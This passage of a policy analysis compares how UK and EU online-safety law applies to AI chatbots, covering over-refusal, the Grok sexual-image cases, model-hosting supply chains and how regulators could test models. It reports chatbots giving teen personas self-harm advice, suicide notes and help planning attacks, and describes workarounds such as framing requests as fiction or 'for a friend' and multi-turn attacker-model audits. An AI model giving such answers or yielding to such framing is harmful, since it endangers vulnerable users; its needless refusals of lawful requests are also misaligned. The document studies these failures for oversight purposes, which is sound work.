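The ban on general monitoring in Article 8 of the European Union's DSA sets a firmer limit. A law requiring a chatbot company to search all the saved conversations it hosts for users would probably breach this rule. A duty to test the model before release would not, because testers can write their own questions. A duty to check each new reply falls between these two cases, because the filter often has to read the user's question as well.

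The UK has no equivalent ban. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, describes general monitoring as just the sort of obligation that the OSA's preventive duties envisage. He adds that any duty to detect and block content must be clear enough to satisfy human rights law. That objection would apply strongly to a bare instruction to "prevent harmful replies", because each company would have to guess what to block. It applies less to a duty to run specified tests and correct the faults they reveal.

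### Lawful questions refused

*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes complaints from supporters of the OSA that it has changed too little, and from critics that it builds in the excessive removal of lawful posts. The equivalent for a model is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a model might refuse to discuss self-harm with a nurse who needs to recognise the signs, a novelist who is writing about it, or a father who wants to know what to say to his daughter.

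Even an accurate filter can refuse many harmless requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot receives a million requests about self-harm, and 10,000 of them ask for instructions. A filter blocks 95% of these dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 3% of the others. It blocks 9,500 dangerous requests and 29,700 harmless ones, so about three quarters of its refusals are mistakes, even though it classifies about 97% of all requests correctly.

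Refusing the nurse is a less serious error than answering the girl, because the nurse can look elsewhere, while the girl might suffer a lasting injury. A model also has more options than a moderator, who must either delete a post or leave it up. It can explain warning signs without describing methods, or ask the father what has happened. But a refusal can also do harm if a distressed teenager takes her question to a worse website. Excessive caution can be hard to detect too, because users notice a flat refusal but may not realise that retraining has made an answer vaguer.

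Both laws give lawful expression some protection. Section 22 of the OSA requires user-to-user providers to have particular regard to it when they choose safety measures. Article 34 of the DSA lists effects on "freedom of expression and information" among the risks that the largest services must assess. Neither provision specifically requires a company to measure how often its model refuses lawful requests. A company could measure this by asking the model harmless questions that sound dangerous and counting the refusals. A regulator should look at that figure together with the rate of dangerous answers, because a model that refused everything would never give a dangerous answer.

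### When should a company tell the police?

In February 2026 Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI over a suspended account. Rei-Anderson, citing *The Guardian*, says that OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the account and that the company suspended it for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI reportedly chose not to notify the Canadian authorities, and the account's owner later carried out a school shooting.

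The case for a duty to report is that the company may be the only one to have seen the warning. Closing the account ends the company's involvement but does not make the person less dangerous. But the importance of a warning is much clearer after an attack than before it. Many people write violent stories or say things in anger, and a company that feared punishment for every missed case would probably report many of them. Police would have to sort through the reports and might visit innocent people because of something they typed in private.

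The OSA's reporting duty covers only child sexual abuse and exploitation. Article 18 of the DSA goes further, requiring a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. That could cover a chatbot company if, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, it hosts its users' prompts. A company that had suspended an account for furthering violence would struggle to claim it suspected nothing, though it might argue it had no reason to expect a particular crime.

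Article 18 requires a company to report threats it becomes aware of, but not to search for them, so it is compatible with the ban on general monitoring. It also applies only to suspected crimes, so a company would not have to report the fifteen-year-old for asking how to hurt herself. A reply that helped her reach a doctor or a crisis line would probably serve her better.

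## What did the Grok cases show about the two laws?

Ofcom and the European Commission both opened cases in January 2026 about sexualised images that the Grok chatbot had made and posted on X. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X, so one group controlled both the model and the network that spread its images. Neither regulator had announced provisional findings by early December 2026. For now, the cases mainly show what each regulator thought it could investigate.

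### How the images spread

Grok has a public account on X. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, tag the account and ask for a change, and the altered picture would appear publicly in the thread. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that requests for the account to undress people escalated throughout December 2025. On 29 December X gave users a new feature for altering real photos, The Independent reported. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

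*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and plain requests were enough. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a CNN report that the episode followed a meeting where Musk expressed frustration about the restrictions on Grok's image tools.

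On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users. In mid-January it said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, so some safeguards were probably working before X announced them.

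Neither change applied to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics, citing its work with *Wired*, said the material made there was far more explicit than anything the account posted on X.

### Counting the images

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, was the first large analysis published. It began with 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned Grok's account. A language model classed at least a quarter of them as requests for images. (AI Forensics' later policy brief describes all 50,000 as image requests, which doesn't match the original report.) About 95% of the posts were replies, and nearly all of these came from someone other than the original poster.

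The findings about the pictures come from a separate collection of 20,000 images from the same eight days. Google's Gemini model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, most of whom were women, and 2% as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked that 2% by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

Bouchaud checked only 100 images by hand to confirm the main percentages, and doesn't claim the collection is exhaustive. Most of the study period also came before the surge. The study is therefore good evidence of what people were using the tool for, but not of the total number of images.

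The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days from 29 December. The Center, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

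The random sample is so large that chance alone would change the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so chance could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classifier errors would widen both ranges.

The Center's definition of "sexualised" matters more. It covered any image that showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's own bikini picture would count, so the three million figure is not a count of illegal images or of people who had refused consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the Center had not tested each image against a legal definition.

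Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its earlier research on X, so an independent check is useful. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the account's images from the first week of January, and reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center's comparable figure was almost two million, which is fairly close even though the methods and dates differ.

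### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Its announcement (Ofcom, 2026) listed duties to assess the risk of illegal content, prevent people from seeing the worst of it, take it down swiftly and keep children away from pornography. It also listed the duty to update the risk assessment before making a significant change to the service.

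In its public reply, X put the responsibility on users. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company referred the BBC to an earlier statement that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as people who upload it. Later in January, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content.

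The first of those statements may help Ofcom. X could argue that pictures from its own bot are not user-generated, so most of the duties on illegal content do not cover them. But X has publicly compared the person who writes the prompt to an uploader, and xAI's terms, as AI Forensics quotes them, say that users "own and are responsible for" what the model produces. A company's terms don't determine what a statute means, but X would find it awkward to tell Ofcom that the pictures are not user-generated while telling users that the pictures are theirs.

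Ofcom may also be able to avoid the problem. The duties listed on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), include managing the risk that people will use the service to commit priority offences. Sharing an intimate image without consent is one of these offences. If a man has Grok post a fake nude of a colleague under her own photograph, he has arguably used X to share it, whoever counts as the picture's author.

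Ofcom also considered a case against xAI, but announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the OSA does not cover such images when a chatbot makes them privately without a web search. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both companies. Ofcom noted that this would cover Grok's development as well as its deployment, including whether xAI had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Data protection law therefore let a British regulator investigate xAI over harmful images when the OSA did not.

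Ofcom did examine the model's behaviour where it could. In February it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In May, X gave Ofcom commitments about illegal hate and terrorist content, but not about Grok's images.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to concentrate on illegal content. It set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on it. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography on X that was supposed to be behind an age check. X had since fixed that fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its evidence and let X respond, and it promised another update before the end of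 the year.

### Joi.com and the age-check route

On 15 January Ofcom opened a case against Novi Ltd, whose site Joi.com offers AI companion characters. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

Ofcom brought this case about children's access to pornography under Part 3 of the OSA, not under the special pornography rules in Part 5. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) cites section 12, on age checks for user-to-user services, and section 36, on the written assessment of whether children can use a service and are likely to.

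Ofcom therefore seems to regard Joi.com as a user-to-user service, and at least some of its pornographic content as user-generated. That would fit its 2024 view that a bot's output is user-generated when one user has made the bot available to others. But Ofcom has not explained its reasoning, and it may be referring to pictures that users share with each other. If Novi persuaded Ofcom that the content came from the company's own model and not from users, the narrower age-check duty in Part 5 could apply instead.

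Both routes regulate who can enter the site, but not what an adult can make there. Ofcom had already used an age-check duty against a more obviously harmful product when it fined Itai Tech Ltd £50,000 because Undress.cc, a site for making nude pictures of people, lacked effective age checks. With effective checks, the company would have met that duty even if every adult customer used the site to make nude pictures of a colleague.

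By mid-November 2026 Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced investigation into Novi* (2026) showed no further step in the Joi.com case.

### The Commission's case

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform. These risks include the spread of illegal content, effects related to gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X* gives the relevant DSA provisions as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2).

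The Commission also alleges that some of Grok's functions were likely to have a critical impact on X's risks, so X should have carried out a separate assessment and submitted the report before deploying them.

To prove this, the Commission has to show that Grok belongs in X's assessment. Vergnolle, who has studied the legal and technical links between the two, concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34. That seems right for an account that posts in X's threads. According to AI Forensics, X also stated in its 2025 risk report that its rules apply to AI-made content however it was produced, which makes it harder to treat Grok as separate.

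Whether the impact was foreseeable is more debatable. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that X has deployed Grok in various ways since 2024, including to generate images. X could argue that the December feature was a modest addition and that nobody could have predicted the surge after Musk's post. The 14-fold increase doesn't show that the surge was foreseeable, because X had to judge the risk beforehand. But requests to undress people were already escalating, and the feature made it easier to alter strangers' photographs in public. Ordinary requests produced the images, so a tester would not have needed thousands of attempts to find the problem.

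X's published annual risk reports suggest that it made no such assessment. Vergnolle found that none of the three reports mentioned or assessed Grok, although AI Forensics adds that they did identify generative AI in general as a significant source of risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's omission is not proof that X made no assessment, because the one that the Commission says X owed was separate from the annual reports.

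The case against X was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle's article appeared. That day the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam adverts. It had opened those proceedings in April 2024, so ten months without findings against X is not unusually slow. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission treats a poor risk assessment as a failing alongside weak safeguards, and faults Meta for, among other things, not sufficiently assessing AI-made adverts that impersonate public figures. Meta can still contest this, but if the Commission took the same approach to X, the company would find it difficult to defend reports that left Grok out.

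A different case against X has gone further, though it does not settle anything about Grok's images. The Commission fined the company €120 million in late 2025 for breaching the DSA's transparency rules. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. Musk's side is challenging the fine, and the US government has said it will join that challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

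### Which law came closer to the model?

Both laws applied more easily to X than to Grok itself. Ofcom said it could not pursue the standalone Grok service for illegal images, and the Commission limited its case to Grok's functions within X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate app could reportedly still undress real people after X had restricted Grok's account.

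AI Forensics wrote in January that the DSA did not cover Grok's website and apps. The Commission's later designation of ChatGPT as a search engine weakens that claim, but xAI would have to assess the app's systemic risks only if the Commission designated the app too. The DSA might also cover the app as a "related system" of X, though that is harder to argue for pictures that never appear on X.

The OSA and the DSA have similar duties to assess new features. Ofcom included the OSA's duty in its case against X, and that duty applies to much smaller services too. The more important difference is which risks a company has to assess. Suppose a stranger has Grok edit a woman's office portrait to show her in a bikini. Since October, Ofcom's case has depended on illegal content, and it is uncertain whether every such picture is illegal. The Commission can count the picture as evidence of harm to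 women or to mental well-being even if it is lawful. The Commission also doesn't need to decide whether the stranger or X's own bot generated it, because Article 34 covers risks from the design of the service.

The DSA therefore came closer to addressing the model, because the Commission is examining what effects on people could be expected from Grok's functions before X released them. Even if the Commission wins, the model might not change. Article 35 requires X to reduce the risks on its platform, which X could do by retraining Grok, filtering its pictures or removing its account from public threads. If X removed the account, the same model could go on producing the same pictures in the app.

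Later tests suggest that the January changes did not solve the problem. In June, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on research showing that users could still make fake nudes with Grok. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a Canadian Centre for Child Protection report that found the chatbot was still generating banned content. These findings don't show how often Grok generates such content, or that X has breached either law. The DSA's advantage is so far theoretical, since neither law has yet produced a decision that requires anyone to change the model.

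Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. She has a good case for Grok on X, because the existing provisions already place the necessary duties on X for the Commission to enforce. Enforcement can do much less about a standalone image generator that no regulator has designated, and both the UK and the EU have since legislated directly on such tools.

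## Which services escape when developer, deployer and user are different people?

xAI made Grok, ran it and belonged to the same group as X, so the regulators had little trouble finding a company to question. It can be much harder with a nudification app, which turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude. One company may train the image model, a hobbyist may modify it, a website may host the modified copy, and somebody else may build the app.

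The OSA gives each service a single provider. Under *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 226* (2023), the provider of a user-to-user service is the entity that controls who can use its user-to-user part, and the provider of a search service is the entity that controls the search engine. For other services, including those under the pornography rules, the provider is the entity that controls which content appears. According to Ofcom's *Regulation checker*, the safety duties fall on that provider. The DSA can cover several companies in a chain, but only those that offer their own intermediary service.

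Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody. Any app he uses has no web search and no way to share pictures.

| Arrangement | Who could prevent the picture? | Who knows about it? | Who has a duty under the OSA or the DSA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App that calls a large company's model | The app company and the model company | Possibly both, but only the app company knows the customer | The app company must check ages (OSA) |
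| App built on a modified open-weight model | The app company | The app company | The app company must check ages (OSA) |
| Site that hosts models for download | The site, but only by withholding the model | Nobody at the site | The site, for the files it hosts (both laws) |
| Model on the man's own computer | The man | The man | Nobody |

### An app that calls another company's model

An app of this kind may be little more than a website with a payment page. It sends the photograph to a large company's model and displays the picture that comes back. The model company can do the most to prevent harm, because it can retrain the model, check each picture before returning it, or close the app's account. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt note in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that output filters often make such images harder to produce with closed models, which people can use only through the developer.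 The model company also processes requests from every app that rents its model, so it may spot a pattern that no single app could see. But it usually doesn't know who the app's customers are or how old they are, and the app company is better placed to ask.

The OSA's pornography rules apply to the app company because they cover any tool it makes available to users, whether it owns or rents that tool. There is a little room to argue that the model company is a provider too. The words "and that entity alone" appear in section 226 for user-to-user and search services but not for pornography services, so two companies might conceivably share control. Even then, the model company's direct customer is the app company, and checking the age of a business would achieve nothing.

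The DSA adds very little. The app may host photographs that its users save, but it generates the fake nudes itself, and the model company only supplies a component. The model company can forbid nudification in its contract and cut off an app that ignores the ban, but neither law requires it to.

### An app built on a modified open-weight model

If the app company downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, no outside company sees the requests or can switch the model off. The original developer could have kept sexual images out of the training data or not released the model. After release, other people can train it further on pictures they choose. Hawkins and colleagues say this makes it hard for an open model's developer to prevent deepfakes completely.

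That leaves the app company in sole control, but its duty under the OSA is still only to check ages. When Ofcom investigated Itai Tech over Undress.cc, the company blocked visitors with UK internet addresses, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026, according to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025).

The block helps British children who might have come across the site, but not a British woman whose photograph somebody uploads from another country, because section 81 protects only people who might see the pictures.

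### Sites that host models for download

Hugging Face and Civitai let users upload models for others to download. Both laws can cover such a site because users share files on it. But a model file is not a nude picture, so the host may have no illegal content to remove unless the file itself breaks the law.

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe two ways in which a model could itself count as illegal content. Some models memorise parts of their training data, and if a simple prompt reproduces an illegal image, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that image. UK law on child abuse images also covers data "capable of conversion" into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale think some generative models would meet that definition. The UK government has taken a narrower view. Its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that models optimised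 to produce child abuse images were not illegal before the Act created a new offence. For fake nudes of adults, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) now makes it a crime to supply a generator, but exempts a host that removes the generator promptly after learning what it is.

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which almost always meant that the model produced realistic images of a particular real person. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times by the end of 2024. The researchers also looked more closely at 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% of them depicted women. Some subjects were barely famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate images with the models, and download counts don't show what people made with them. Only 14.5%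 of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags.

In 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that found about 5,000 of the models had moved to Hugging Face, and notes that other copies may remain on users' machines. In July 2025 Civitai blocked UK visitors. It blamed the OSA's age checks, risk assessments and personal liability for staff in a notice copied in the forum post *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. The Act therefore affected a hosting site without making it examine its models.

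Hosts are also likely to stay below the DSA's top tier. Gorwa and Veale note that GitHub, a huge site for sharing software, reported only 11 to 12 million monthly EU users in August 2023, about a quarter of the threshold. The threshold counts only people who use the site itself, so if a developer downloads a model and builds an app with five million customers, the host gains one user.

### What could a host check?

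Rei-Anderson doubts that Hugging Face could effectively assess the risk of every model it hosts. The OSA may not require that, because the assessment under section 9 is of the service, and a host could assess types of model instead of individual files. The host still has to decide which files to remove. Gorwa and Veale distinguish between what the uploader intended a model for, what people have done with it, and what it could do.

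Intention is the easiest to check. Software can scan every name, tag and description, and many deepfake models carry the name of the person they depict. Civitai's old policy concentrated on the sample pictures that advertised a model, so an uploader could satisfy it by choosing innocent samples. Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking for evidence that the person depicted has consented, which the uploader would have to supply.

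Banning repeat offenders could also achieve a lot. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, almost exactly half had uploaded only one. The other half had uploaded about 96% of the models, and one account had posted 975. Some of those banned would return under new names, but they would have to start again.

A host mostly depends on reports to find out what people have done with a model, because the pictures appear on other people's computers. But a woman who finds a fake nude of herself may not know which model produced it.

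Testing what each model could do is the most ambitious option. Hugging Face had more than 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues studied it. If an automated test took ten minutes, testing them all would take 200,000 hours, or just over eight days on 1,000 machines. A bigger obstacle than computing time is that the results would be hard to use. A general image model might fail even though most people use it for landscapes, and a model that passed could fail after a small modification. Testing for child abuse images could itself produce illegal material. A law that made hosts test every upload might also breach the DSA's ban on general monitoring, though hosts could still choose to test.

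Testing only the most popular models would also be inadequate, because the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models accounted for only about a tenth of all downloads in that category. A more realistic duty would be to check names and descriptions automatically, then look more closely at any models that those checks or users flag. Civitai has said that it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making realistic pictures of children. That is encouraging, but it is easier for a site to ban a whole category than to judge whether an adult consented.

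A host has more control if it also lets visitors run a model on its own computers. It is then in much the same position as an app company and can filter the model's output. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded a language model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained it on more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the download but switching off the online demonstration. Staff later blocked the model altogether.

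### A model on the user's own computer

Once the man has the model on his laptop, he alone controls it and nobody else sees what he makes with it. Neither law covers that output, even if the host had duties about the model file.

He may still be committing a crime. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one. The police are unlikely to find out unless he shares the image or they search his computer for another reason. If he posts it on a social network, that network is the first company involved that has a duty under either law to deal with the image itself.

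### Agents

An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening websites, running programs and sending messages. If the man tells an agent to make the picture and post it in a social network group, the picture becomes user-generated content there, just as if he had posted it himself.

The maker of GPT-4chan tried something similar before the OSA existed. He connected the model to 4chan, where it posted more than 30,000 anonymous messages before he turned it off, as Gorwa and Veale recount. Under today's Act, the forum would have to treat these as users' posts and remove the illegal ones. It would have to deal with thousands of posts separately, although the person running the bot could stop them all at once. The OSA would place no duty on him, because he ran a bot on someone else's service rather than providing his own.

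Most of what an agent can do doesn't involve posting. It might email the picture to the woman's employer, order prints of it, or use her details to open an account. The OSA exempts email services, and neither law gives the agent's supplier a clear duty to prevent any of these actions. If the agent searches the web, its supplier may be running a search service, but the resulting duties cover what the search finds and presents, not the agent's later actions.

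### Should developers have the duties?

The main argument for regulating developers is that only they control the original training, and a single improvement there can reach every app that uses the model. A two-person app company may not have the money or skill to test a model properly. Developers' release decisions also seem to matter. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of deepfake models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its open-weight image model Flux. By December, 44% of the small Flux add-ons that users posted there were for depicting real people. Better image quality and easier modification could plausibly explain the rise, though the timing doesn't prove that Flux caused it.

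The opposing argument is that a developer can't see or control what strangers do with a model after its release. Most uses of a capable image model are harmless, and a developer that had to answer for the harmful ones might stop releasing models openly. Rei-Anderson warns that over-enforcement could hamper open-source development. That would also hurt researchers, who can examine and modify an open model in ways that a company offering only a chat window may not allow.

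In 2026 the House of Lords debated who should be responsible when different people develop, deploy and use an AI model. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Lord Clement-Jones asks for rules that "define control across the entire AI supply chain" and require providers to document their technical designs for Ofcom. Lord Davies of Gower, responding to a proposal to make supplying certain harmful chatbots a crime, asks whether the engineer, the employee who launched the product, the managers or the investors would be guilty, and whether Apple would be liable for listing the app. His objection is strong against prison sentences but weaker against a regulatory duty, which can fall on a named company for a specific task.

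The more control a developer keeps over its model, the further its duty should go. When a company rents a model for its app, the developer can still retrain the model, filter its output and drop the customer, so the complaint that it cannot control later uses is only partly true. With open weights, the complaint is largely true after release, but the developer still chose the training data and could have tested how easily people could misuse the model. A duty limited to those earlier choices would not make the developer responsible for every picture people generate with the model. The EU's AI Act already places some duties on developers, and Australia has rules for sites that distribute models.

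A new duty could also miss some developers, depending on its wording. An amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) proposed that generative AI providers assess the risk of child abuse images whether or not the OSA covers them. But it applied to "a provider of an online service", which may not describe a developer that publishes a model on someone else's site and never runs it for the public.

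Even a well-drafted duty on developers would miss the hobbyists who turn general models into tools for depicting a particular woman. Many share their files for free or for small tips, and few would carry out a formal risk assessment. Criminal law can apply to these hobbyists if the police can identify them. The company hosting the files is often the only one that can stop them from reaching thousands of users, and it has to act before copies spread.

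## How could a regulator tell whether a model complies?

A regulator can judge a social network by how well its systems work, such as how quickly it deals with reports, and by how much illegal content still circulates. Inspectors can sample a week's posts, count the illegal ones and see how many people viewed them. A private chatbot has no public posts to sample. The closest equivalent is a failure rate, which measures how often the model gives a harmful answer to a defined set of requests under stated conditions.

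Test conditions can change the result a great deal. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a chatbot helps a fifteen-year-old hide skipped meals. The regulator's testers have to decide how to word the question, how many times to ask it, in which languages, and whether to ask outright or after an hour of friendly conversation. They can use the public app with an account registered to a fifteen-year-old, or the API, which connects other companies' software to the model and often has fewer safeguards. They also have to record which version of the model answered and set a rule for scoring mixed replies, such as one that gives the advice and then a helpline number.

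### What a clean test proves

Let p be the failure rate, the chance that one request gets a harmful answer. The expected number of failures in n requests is np. If the requests are independent, the chance that the model answers all of them safely is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that fails on average once in 100,000 relevant requests has only about a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 tests, so it will probably get a perfect score. If the public then sends it a million such requests a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

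The regulator doesn't know p, the probability that the model fails a test, but it can estimate an upper limit from the results. If n independent tests find no failure, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%, which would allow up to 300 failures among a million daily requests.

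To show that the rate of harmful answers is below one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 tests with no harmful answer. People can't read that many answers, so another model has to judge most of them. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, staff will have 300 false alarms to check. Missing a harmful answer is more serious, because nobody will look at an answer that the judge has passed.

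A test result applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Asking one question 10,000 times gives a good estimate of the failure rate for that question but little information about other wordings. The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of plain requests for dangerous advice and on 20% of those disguised as fiction or homework. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of about 10%. If only 1% of real requests are disguised, the rate in real use is about 0.3%, and if 5% are, it is about 1.1%. Multiplying a test percentage by the number of users can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of failures in real use.

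Published tests also become less useful over time, partly because developers can train their models to pass them. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page describes a public set of 400 harmful requests as saturated, which generally means that it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. The page's results come from giving models each request directly, whereas the original test applied 16 attack methods to the requests. A regulator would need to keep some of its requests secret and replace them regularly.

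### Tests with invented teenagers

Viscount Colville told the House of Lords that the Online Safety Act Network, a British policy group, had opened an account on "ChatGPT-5" as a 13-year-old, according to Parallel Parliament. Within two minutes, he said, the chatbot was advising the supposed child on how to cut herself "safely", and within 40 it had listed pills for an overdose. Both timings match a test that the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran in July 2025 on an older model, GPT-4o, so he was probably describing that test.

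In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate registered three free ChatGPT accounts as American 13-year-olds. "Bridget" was depressed, "Sophie" wanted to lose weight and "Brad" was curious about drink and drugs. Each had a list of 20 questions and up to two hours to ask them, and the researchers also followed up on the chatbot's suggestions. ChatGPT gave Sophie advice on hiding her eating habits from her family after 25 minutes, and wrote suicide notes for Bridget after 72 minutes. When it refused, the researchers could usually get an answer by saying the question was for a friend or a presentation.

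The researchers then sent each of the 60 questions to GPT-4o 20 times through the API. They read the 1,200 answers and labelled 638 (53%) as harmful. Campaigners quote this figure most. The Center chose the questions because they were risky, so the figure does not show how often teenagers' conversations contain harmful answers. The API also has no account with a registered age, so the figure does not measure how the app treats a child. And repeating 60 questions provides less information than asking 1,200 different ones would.

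The Center repeated the exercise after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as safer. The researchers sent 120 prompts to each model, Quinn explains in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them (53%). GPT-4o did so for 43%, according to slides by Kaun (2026), who presented the Center's research at a meeting in May. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

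The Center had only weak evidence for its conclusion that the newer model was more dangerous. If the two models were equally safe, a gap of ten points between two sets of 120 answers would turn up by chance about one time in six. The Center's two results for GPT-4o, 53% and 43%, are just as far apart. GPT-4o also refused to write a fictional suicide note in the second test, although it had written notes for Bridget late in a long conversation. The difference between 99% and 9% is far too large to be chance, and suggests that OpenAI had changed how the model ends its answers.

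These results apply to GPT-4o and GPT-5, and OpenAI has released several models since. The Center also intends to test ChatGPT 6, according to Better Internet for Kids' note of the May meeting (2026).

A later study by the Center and CNN covered more companies. Between November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys asked ten chatbots for help in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and the bombing of synagogues (Engadget, *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS International, Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%.

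Google objected that when it ran the prompts itself, its current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of them. It added that the model gave no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web holds, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Others can test the first claim if Google publishes the answers. The second depends on what should count as harmful. A map of a school is harmless in most conversations, and the case for refusing to provide it depends on what the boy has already said he wants to do. A regulator would have to settle that question before it could count harmful answers.

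### Longer conversations

Most of the Center's figures come from fixed lists of prompts. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University in Canada, tested whole conversations. An open-source model played the user, starting with a harmless question and working towards one of ten harmful goals, such as encouraging a child to self-harm. A second model scored every reply from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more convincing and specific answers. A conversation counted as a successful attack if any reply scored at least 0.75.

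The researchers tried each goal up to three times in English and three times in French on each system, making 420 conversations in all. Of these, 145 succeeded, or 35%, but the systems differed enormously:

| System | Model that answered | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, API | GPT-5.3-chat | 62% |
| ChatGPT, app | Mostly GPT-5.3-mini, sometimes GPT-5.5 | 38% |
| Gemini, API | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% |
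| Gemini, app | Not given | 67% |
| Claude, API | Claude Haiku | 2% |
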